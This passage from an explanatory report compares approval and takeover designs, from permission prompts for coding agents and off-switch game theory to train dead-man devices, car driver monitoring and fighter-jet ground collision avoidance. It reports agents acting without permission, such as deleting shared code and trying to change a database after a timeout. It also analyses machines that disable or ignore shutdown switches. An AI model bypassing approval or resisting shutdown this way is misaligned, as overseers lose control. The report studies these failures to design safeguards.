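| Participant, for every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model first, then participant | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

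Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing the tasks needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

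The reason the rule-writers approved so much when prompted is less clear. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, against 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Some of this difference is due to selection, because the "never" rules had already blocked requests that the rule-writers would have refused. But even if every action blocked by a rule counts as a refusal, the rule-writers let through 60%. Perhaps people who have set up a safeguard feel less need to be careful, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

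Yan's participants faced no real consequences, and an agent doing more than it was asked is less serious than an agent causing harm. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group only, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

People asked to approve every action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. They answered only 18 prompts, each of which named the sum of money or the recipient in plain language, and the right answer to more than a third was to refuse. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help by itself, perhaps because the session was too short for anyone to tire.

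### Plans, previews and rare requests

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it arrives once, before the work begins, in ordinary language. It also concerns what the developer wanted, which the developer knows better than any reviewer. Wu and colleagues found that developers mostly interrupt agents for misunderstanding the task (a reason for 65%) or taking a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). A risky command was a reason for only 34%.

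Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Users often reject a plan to ask for a better one, and nobody has planted dangerous plans to see how many people notice. A plan can also be too general to reveal the danger. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared copies of code because it had misread an instruction. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have looked harmless, so approving plans can't replace checking the actions that carry them out.

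A command does not reveal its effects, so a preview shows them to the developer before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that lets an agent run commands but keeps all changes to files provisional. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can undo the changes. At the end, the developer reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent accesses a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file.

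The tests of YoloFS included 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained provisional, so a person could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and the success rate was about the same.

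No people took part in these tests, so they don't show that a developer would reject those last three changes. In one, an installer had replaced the project's settings with plausible defaults, which a tired reviewer could easily accept. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, while the list of changes from a real session could run to hundreds of files. Still, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to allow four risky types of action, including destructive commands, though those developers may simply be more careful people.

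Fewer prompts should tire the developer less, and if a machine has filtered the requests, a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve a refusal. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and an automated reviewer flags 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the rest. It would flag about five actions in a thousand, and nearly one in five of those would be harmful, which would give the developer good reason to keep reading the prompts.

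Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an assistant for database work that follows this design and shows a prompt only when an action looks risky or does not match the request. Claude Code usually refuses a flagged action and lets the agent try something else. Yan's experiment gives some support for refusing, because people approved 46% of the overreach that the model referred to them. Refusing also blocks harmless actions, which make up four in five of those flagged in the example, but the agent can often finish the job another way. A prompt is probably still worth the interruption for the few actions that matter most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

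### When the request times out

A paused coding agent is normally in a safe state, and waiting mainly wastes the developer's time. It could therefore wait indefinitely, unlike a robotaxi in a traffic lane. But people use these agents so that work continues while they are away, and many products limit the wait.

According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its coding agent Jules writes a plan before any code, and if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. This veto window is fairly low-risk, because Jules works on a copy of the project in a separate virtual machine and the user can still look at the result. In January 2026 Google added a second agent to criticise plans that nobody has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this cut task failures by 9.5%, but that figure doesn't measure how much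 harm was avoided.

OpenClaw, another AI agent, instead denies a command by default if it needs approval and the app that would display the request is unavailable. YoloFS also denies a request that times out, so that the agent can work on something else.

HiveMQ's software, which connects industrial machines, can either wait for approval or go ahead when nobody responds. *Set Human Oversight*, from HiveMQ, describes a "Supervised" setting for reversible actions, such as adjusting an alarm threshold, and a "Controlled" setting for high-impact ones. If nobody answers in time, a controlled action does not run. But if the customer hasn't specified what a request should do, the software waits five minutes and then continues "as if a person approved it". HiveMQ tells customers to set refusal explicitly for controlled actions, which is good advice because a forgotten setting might otherwise let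 a high-impact action run without approval.

HiveMQ also warns that a controlled action works only if someone is there to respond. For nights, it suggests alerting a person on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or letting the agent continue after a short timeout. The last option removes human control when nobody is watching, and HiveMQ recommends it only for actions that can tolerate running without approval.

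Treating silence as a refusal can also go wrong when the agent is asking to use a safeguard, such as planning before it codes. In the coding tool Cursor, a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user described telling the agent to plan before coding and then turning to another task. The agent asked to enter planning mode, got no answer and received a message that the user had rejected the request. Cursor's staff confirmed the behaviour and suggested choosing planning mode before submitting the task.

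In an earlier thread, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, an agent asked questions about a plan, got no answer, then built the plan without permission and tried to change a database. Cursor called this a known issue. Another user complained in *Switch Timer is useless* that an expired request had blocked work they had already approved, and argued that "A timeout is not a rejection." The complaint is fair, because an agent may drop a step the user wanted if a timeout is reported to it as a rejection. If it is told only that nobody answered, it can keep the request open or do something harmless in the meantime.

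An automated approver can also fail to return a decision. If Snowflake's reviewer crashes or takes too long, the user sees the ordinary permission prompt, while Claude Code blocks the action if its reviewer returns no verdict. Showing the prompt keeps work moving if someone is present, but blocking is safer for an agent that runs unattended, provided that doing nothing is harmless.

Rejecting a request when nobody answers may not be safe in a factory. One of HiveMQ's sample configurations has an agent ask permission for an emergency stop of a production line after a measurement fails its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running.

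## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to wait

Coding agents usually wait for approval because the software around them makes them wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine could have its own reason to wait. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal normally has a reason not to wait, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. It does better if it disables the switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

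The off-switch game is played between a human and a machine that tries to maximise value for the human without knowing exactly what the human values. The machine is considering one action, worth U to the human, where U is positive if the action is good and negative if it is harmful. The human knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or impose a hold on itself by proposing the action and waiting. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.

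### What waiting is worth

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the machine's probabilities. Since the machine can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, the best it can do without asking is max(E[U], 0).

If the machine waits and the human always chooses rightly, only the good actions go ahead, and the average result is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than max(E[U], 0), the best average result the machine can get by deciding alone, because the human chooses separately for good and bad actions, while the machine has to make one choice that covers both.

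Suppose an action is worth +10 with a chance of 0.7 and −30 with a chance of 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 9 = −2, so without a human the machine should switch itself off. Waiting is worth 7. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead, and waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 9e, or 7 − 16e. The table compares this action with a safer one:

| | Riskier action | Safer action |
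|---|---|---|
| Chance of +10 | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of −30 | 30% | 5% |
| Value of acting at once | −2 | 8 |
| Value of switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Value of waiting, if the human never errs | 7 | 9.5 |
| Value of waiting, if the human errs at rate e | 7 − 16e | 9.5 − 11e |
| Waiting is best if e is below | about 44% | about 14% |

The machine has less to gain from asking about the safer action, so it takes fewer human mistakes to make waiting worse than acting. If the machine were certain that an action was worth 8, waiting would be only as good as acting if the human never erred, and worse if the human erred at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

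A single error rate doesn't show whether an approver tends to block good actions or allow bad ones. An approver who says yes to everything errs only on bad actions, but does so every time, so waiting for approval is worth exactly as much as acting without it. For the riskier action, both are worth −2, so the machine should switch itself off rather than ask. Anthropic's testers, who let through 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, were close to this kind of approver.

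Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a more helpful kind of error, in which people choose wrongly less often as the stakes rise. Suppose the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let π(U) be the chance that the human allows an action worth U. The gain from waiting, compared with the machine's best choice alone, is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because the human's choice carries information. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. Waiting is better when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume a bell curve or a particular pattern of errors,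 and shows that the machine's choice still depends on only five statistics.

### Delay and silence

The original game has no penalty for asking. If the delay from each request reduces the payoff by c, waiting is best for the riskier action when e is below (7 − c)/16 and for the safer one when e is below (1.5 − c)/11. With c = 1, the limits fall from 44% to 37.5% and from 14% to about 4.5%. Once c reaches 1.5, the machine has no reason to ask about the safer action even if the human is never wrong. The condition for the safer action is the designer's test for whether a hold is worthwhile, with the machine's estimates in place of the designer's.

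The human in the game also always answers. Suppose instead that there is a probability n that nobody answers, and that any answer given is correct. If silence means no, waiting for approval of the safer action is worth 9.5(1 − n), which beats acting only if n is below about 16%. If silence means yes, waiting is worth 9.5 − 1.5n, which beats acting whenever there is any chance of an answer. So a machine that expects its user to be away has reason to prefer a veto window (silence means yes) for the safer action and a hold (silence means no) for the riskier one.

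### A machine that is confident and wrong

All these calculations use the machine's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of harm is 30%, but the machine puts it at 0.1%. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.96 and that waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 0.3% of the time. If the human errs 1% of the time, the machine acts, even though the true value of acting is −2 and that of waiting is 6.84.

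*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds this objection into a series of small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine learns what a human values while helping. One machine in ten has a programming mistake, a flipped sign that can make a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. The sign matters in half of those cases, and the faulty machine then takes the harmful action whatever the human tells it. The average loss from this is 2.5, while no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so people would do better not to use the machine at all. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the instruction.

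Carey then had the machine shut down automatically when told to. The human could order a modest action worth 1 and shut down any machine that did something else, for an average value of 0.9. But the loss returned if the faulty machine could avoid the point where the shutdown instruction worked. Rewarding the machine for shutting down was no better. A large reward made the properly working machines shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine expected to earn if it wasn't shut down worked if avoiding the button left the machine worse off, but failed if doing so brought even a trivial benefit.

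Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. They also show why designers can't simply make a machine very uncertain. Too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Its average value is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Aiming for that match is good advice for a designer who can check the machine's probabilities, but an off switch is largely for mistakes the designer missed. Carey's conclusion that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button" seems right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when much of the rest of the system is faulty.

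Another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this alongside overconfidence and human irrationality as conditions that can undo the result. It also describes Christiano's alternative, in which developers train a machine by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. That could work without finely judged uncertainty, but only if the training has the intended effect.

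### When each side knows something different

The human in the original game knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

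| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is +2. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and only users with version 2.0 agree. The average rises to 1.75. So a machine can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even though both want the same thing.

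In this example, the assistant helps the user by not asking. A designer therefore cannot rely on shared goals alone to keep the human in the decision, and an observer might struggle to tell this assistant from a faulty one that bypasses people for bad reasons.

The assistant could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that full communication works this way in general, but partial communication may not. They construct games in which allowing the machine one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the human more information can also make the machine wait less. A permission prompt that shows everything relevant therefore removes this reason to bypass the user, but a prompt that is only slightly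 more informative might not.

### Many decisions instead of one

Recent extensions add penalties for oversight and cover decisions made over time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a penalty for each question and for each check by the human. In one of its cases, a machine that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about the doubtful ones. Its requests no longer help the human tell good proposals from bad, so the human may shut down a good one, and the extra questions and checks add penalties. This holds even if the human never gets tired.

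In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which there is only one step, the human always oversees, and oversight can only permit the action or shut the machine down. The machine's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what the human values. This makes the design easier to apply to machines that learn by trial and error, but badly chosen rewards could teach a machine not to ask.

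Over many steps, a machine could also erode human control or create other programs that ignore the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore includes limits on both in its definition of a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction and shutdown. Carey's games had raised the second problem, since a machine that protects its own switch may still build a helper without one.

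### Stopping the machine whatever it calculates

Developers can require a machine to wait even when its own estimates favour acting. In the example of the safer action, suppose the human errs 20% of the time. If the machine's estimates are right, waiting is worth 7.3 and acting 8, so the requirement lowers the expected value by 0.7 per action. If the true chance of harm is 30% instead of 5%, waiting is worth 3.8 and acting −2, so the requirement raises it by 5.8. The requirement raises the expected value overall if the machine underestimates the risk in this way more than about 11% of the time.

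Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct takes this approach. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code bans certain actions and that Microsoft has asked for feedback. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company published the 37-page draft on 14 September 2026 to guide its in-house models from 2027.

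A rule like this can apply even when the model is certain of its goal, but the model has to follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. Failing a task is also unsafe when not doing it causes harm, as with the emergency stop in HiveMQ's factory example.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a theoretical study of how a machine could learn to care for others, keeps the off switch outside the values that the machine learns. OpenAI has built something similar for its research computers, a central system that can halt a research job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes this system among the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

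The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the mechanism. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request if it has been withdrawn. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

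This comes close to the small, separate module Carey recommended, because the check does not depend on the model's beliefs about its goal. The 35 seconds start only when someone, or a monitoring model, decides to intervene, so a problem that takes an hour to notice runs for an hour and 35 seconds. Blocking further output would not by itself stop a program the model had already started, or a copy of the model running on computers outside the system.

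If Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This is a sensible default for research, where an outage mostly wastes computing time. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. The models that customers use have separate shutdown arrangements.

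## Trains and cars that stop when the driver does not respond

A dead-man device stops a train when its driver no longer responds. It is one of the simplest takeover designs, because it only has to cut the power and apply the brakes, and a stopped train is normally safe. The hard part is detecting that the driver is ill or asleep, which no pedal or button can sense directly. Engineers therefore choose something that a fit driver does and an unfit one probably won't do, and the device brakes when the driver doesn't do it.

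### From a held pedal to a request for an answer

The oldest way to check that a train driver is responsive is to require constant pressure on a handle or pedal. Letting go cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes at once, with no warning. A train at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, and if its brakes slow it by 3.6 km/h each second, it stops in about 390 metres. This design can fail because a collapsed driver may keep the pedal down.

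The German system, Sifa (short for the German for "safety driving circuit"), checks for a change in pressure instead. In the common version, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver misses a release, a light comes on, a buzzer follows for a few seconds, and then the train brakes. If the light and buzzer last five seconds together, and the driver collapses on the pedal just after pressing it again, the train runs for 35 seconds, or about 970 metres at 100 km/h, before the brakes come on. If the driver collapses at a random moment, the train runs for 20 seconds on average, or about 560 metres. Another version also measures the distance travelled, so that a fast train does not go much further than a slow one between checks.

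A driver who must release the pedal at least every 30 seconds does so at least 480 times in four hours. Newer vigilance devices reduce this burden by restarting the timer whenever the driver moves the power or brake control. If the driver does nothing for a set period, the device shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then brakes. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, an official Australian study of a fatal accident, noted that only devices linked to both the driver's tasks and the train's speed could complete this cycle in under 60 seconds. A train at 100 km/h travels 1,670 metres in 60 seconds.

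### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, at about 7:13 a.m. with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. The driver very probably lost consciousness soon afterwards because of a heart condition. The train kept accelerating under full power and entered a curve at about 117 km/h, nearly twice the 60 km/h limit. It overturned 88 seconds after leaving the station and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died, and the other 42 people on board were all injured.

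The train had a dead-man device, which worked when investigators tested it afterwards. To keep it from applying the brakes, the driver had to either twist the power handle or hold a foot pedal in a middle position. Pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly would trigger the brakes, which ought to have offered some protection if the driver slumped. But on the trains that investigators measured, it took 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, which then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The driver weighed 118 kilograms. When police volunteers of the same height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal in place.

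The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known for 14 years that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down. One of its instructors reported in November 1988 that his own legs did this. The manufacturer could not reproduce the problem at first, but accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver of more than 115 kilograms. Nobody fixed it, so the device had almost no chance of working if a heavy driver collapsed in the wrong position.

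Some drivers also defeated the device on purpose by wedging the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 cars of a random sample. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from using the device, which may be one reason some of them wedged the pedal. There is no evidence that the driver at Waterfall did so.

The guard, at the other end of the train, was meant to be a second defence. He could have called the driver on the intercom, rung a bell or applied the emergency brakes, but he did none of these. He told the official inquiry that he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

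The guard was used to fast trains, which helps explain his delay. The train had been running fast for much of the previous 15 minutes, and in the week up to the accident 37% of trains exceeded the speed limits on the stretch after Waterfall. He also knew the driver to be cautious, and he was probably very tired. State Rail had not trained guards to recognise a runaway train. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, who expected a guard to contact them before using the emergency brakes. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's air traffic study faced a similar difficulty.

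### What a vigilance device would have done

Tangaras had no vigilance device, although several other types of train in the state did. A study for the inquiry concluded that a device like those on some of the state's intercity trains would have prevented the accident. The margin was small, because the driver's last action was probably to apply full power, which would have restarted the timer about 68 seconds before the train reached a signal near the curve.

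If the device had applied the brakes after 60 seconds, they would have had eight seconds to slow the train. At 3.6 km/h per second, the train would have lost almost 30 km/h, enough to bring it below the roughly 110 km/h at which it would overturn. A 70-second cycle would have been too slow. The investigators warned against treating vigilance devices as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man device, because a train on another stretch of track might reach a dangerous speed sooner.

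In January 2005, the Special Commission of Inquiry recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against derailment or collision if the driver is incapacitated, according to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) by ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator. The state government supported this in principle and said nearly all of the Sydney operator's passenger trains already met the standard through some combination of dead-man devices, vigilance devices and trainstops, which brake a train that passes a red signal. The regulator required two defences on any train with only one person in the cab. Investigators also wanted stricter medical examinations, which should have identified the driver's heart risk and kept him from driving until doctors had it under control.

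The inquiry also asked for automatic train protection, which compares a train's speed and position with what the track and signals allow and brakes if the driver exceeds those limits. It does not need to detect whether the driver is conscious. At Waterfall, a system that enforced the limit on the curve would have slowed the train even with the pedal held down. But it needs equipment along the track as well as on the train to supply the limits. Tangaras were due to have it by June 2018, but ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) gave a forecast of September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident.

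Trains with automatic train protection still need the other devices. If the driver fell unconscious, the train could keep running within the speed limit, past stations where it should stop, until it reached a red signal.

### Drivers who answer without paying attention

An action that a driver repeats hundreds of times in a shift can become automatic. In East Germany, several serious accidents happened after drivers fell asleep while the pedal was still being pressed, possibly out of habit. The state railway responded with a version of Sifa in which a light came on at random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button to acknowledge it. An unpredictable light is harder to acknowledge out of habit, but pressing the button proves only that the driver noticed the light, not that the driver is watching the signals.

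A near miss in New Zealand shows that a driver can be responsive without being attentive. *Rail inquiry RO-2024-104* (Transport Accident Investigation Commission, 2026) describes how a freight train with 39 wagons passed two stop signals at Kereone station on 2 August 2024. A maintenance vehicle had just left the train's line and was waiting on the parallel track. The driver had been listening to music and had sent a text message from a personal phone while driving, and missed the radio conversation about the vehicle because of the phone. The driver had also checked the traffic information earlier, expected to meet nobody, and misread the signals as clear. A train controller noticed and radioed the driver to stop, and nobody was hurt.

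A driver who can send a text message can also press a button, so a vigilance device would probably have registered this driver as fit, although this was not a case of a driver cancelling an alarm by habit. The Commission instead pointed to engineering controls that protect against human error. The railway had not fully adopted these controls, which could have prevented the incident.

### Cars that check hands and eyes

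Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake for long periods while the driver remains responsible and has to supervise. The international rules for such systems are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The car has to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and it has to track the driver's eyes, or head position if it can't see the eyes. Above 10 km/h, the regulation as first adopted sets these latest times for each step:

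| | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | after 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | after 5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Instruction to take control immediately | not tied to a time | 5 s after the stronger request |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 10 s after the stronger request | 10 s after the stronger request |
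| Longest total delay | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s |
| Distance at 100 km/h | 690 m, or 830 m | 500 m |

The manufacturer may skip steps or start with a stronger warning. A car can therefore respond sooner than the table shows, but this causes more nuisance activations.

If the driver still does not respond, a "risk mitigation function" takes over. *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, defines it as an emergency function that steers for a limited time to bring the car to a safe stop. If the car's assistance system can propose or start lane changes, the function must also be able to change lanes on a highway. It should head for a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe. Regulation 171 does not require this of simpler systems, so those cars may stop in their current lane.

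Stopping in a lane is more dangerous for a car than for a train, because railway signals keep other trains away. When the train at Waterfall overturned, it disturbed the electrical circuits on the neighbouring track. The signals there turned red and stopped an oncoming train with about 800 passengers some four kilometres away. On a motorway, each driver behind a stopped car has to notice it in time. Even where traffic is slow, a stopped car can do harm, as San Francisco's stalled robotaxis did. The harm a needless stop can do is a good reason to give drivers who have merely looked away several warnings first.

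A car's sensors can be fooled much as a pedal can. According to the regulation, they detect physical signs and cannot directly tell whether a driver's mind is on the road. To count as attentive again, a driver has to look back for a "sufficient duration", which may be as short as 200 milliseconds in some situations. A driver could try to satisfy the system with a series of quick glances, so manufacturers must have a way to deal with those, such as requiring a longer look. They must also include a way to lock a driver out of the system for the rest of the journey, at the latest once the car has begun a second emergency stop. Otherwise, a driver could ignore the warnings and restart the system after each stop.

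### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Testers can struggle to tell exactly when a car has begun its emergency stop, since the slowing may look like ordinary driving at first. In November 2025, France proposed that manufacturers provide an objective way to determine that moment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). Testers could then check whether the warnings and hazard lights came on at the right time. The consumer testing body Euro NCAP also considers how a car responds to an unresponsive driver when it assesses assistance systems.

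In 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft of further amendments to Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs reports that during the discussions Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that extending hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. A car that allows hands-off driving also can no longer treat hands off the wheel as a sign of trouble, so it has to rely more on its camera.

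A car that drives itself needs a different rule, because its driver may be allowed to stop watching the road. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to hand control back safely and to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. Late changes to the text, which became UN Regulation 185, amended the requirements for what the car does as a fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The fallback matters more than in an assisted car because there may be no driver to ask.

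### Pausing a device instead of switching it off

Devices that take over too often give people a reason to disable them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of emergency braking in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. If a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the system may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch it off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which leaves them without protection when they may need it.

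Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the system for a preset time. The system then resumes by itself and tells the driver that it has done so. "Intervenability" is Herrmann's term for designing automated systems so that people can easily make such temporary changes. These changes differ from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

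An emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Herrmann argues that people therefore tend to avoid it, and either let a process run even when they would rather change it or find an unofficial way round it. The red-flag sticks under the Tangara desks were roughly this kind of workaround. They spared drivers the effort of holding the pedal but removed its protection for as long as they stayed in place. With Sifa, by contrast, each release of the pedal counts for only 30 seconds, after which the device checks again without anyone having to switch it back on.

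Briefly pausing the truck's braking system looks much safer than switching it off, because the driver may forget to switch it back on. If a driver pauses it for 20 seconds at each of 20 junctions in a day, the truck is unprotected for less than seven minutes, compared with an hour or more if the driver forgets. However, those minutes all fall where other cars are merging, which is probably where a collision is most likely. At 80 km/h the truck covers about 440 metres in each pause, and the driver has to react unaided if the car in front brakes.

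Herrmann proposes recording repeated pauses and changing the system in response. If drivers press the button at every junction, the truck could use location data to suppress the braking there automatically and sound a clear warning in the cab. That would save drivers effort, but it would also suppress the braking for those who had not asked for it. A better change, where the sensors allow it, would be to make the system distinguish a merging car from one about to cause a crash. The proposal is conceptual, and Herrmann did not test whether drivers with a pause button would have fewer accidents.

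Automatic resumption also isn't right for every interruption. Under Regulation 171, if a driver accelerates beyond the speed set by the assistance system, the system must resume control of the speed afterwards. If the driver brakes harder than the system, it must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. The distinction makes sense because a driver who brakes may have seen a hazard that the car missed, and the hazard may still be there when the driver releases the pedal.

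## Aircraft that take the controls: ground collision avoidance and emergency landing

A train or car can brake to a halt if its driver stops responding, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a device that replaces the pilot must be able to fly it. The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a system that briefly takes the controls to keep the jet from hitting the ground, then returns them to the pilot. Garmin Autoland, an option on many small aircraft, flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it. Autoland did this in a real emergency for the first time on 20 December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board who chose not to cancel it.

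### How the F-16 system works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget their height. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

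Skoog, the NASA engineer who managed the project, describes the method in 2009 slides titled *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. It scans a stored map of ground heights around that path and builds a profile from the highest point at each distance. When the predicted path touches this profile, the autopilot takes over. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the jet rolls abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets the controls back.

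Auto GCAS uses only the flight path and the ground, and doesn't check whether the pilot is awake. Devices that test alertness, like those on trains, need the driver to do something. Auto GCAS doesn't need such a test because, as Aviation Today (2018) explains, a conscious pilot who knew where the jet was would already have reacted. In the takeover formula, waiting raises q, the chance that the human would not have acted in time, even though the system measures nothing about the human.

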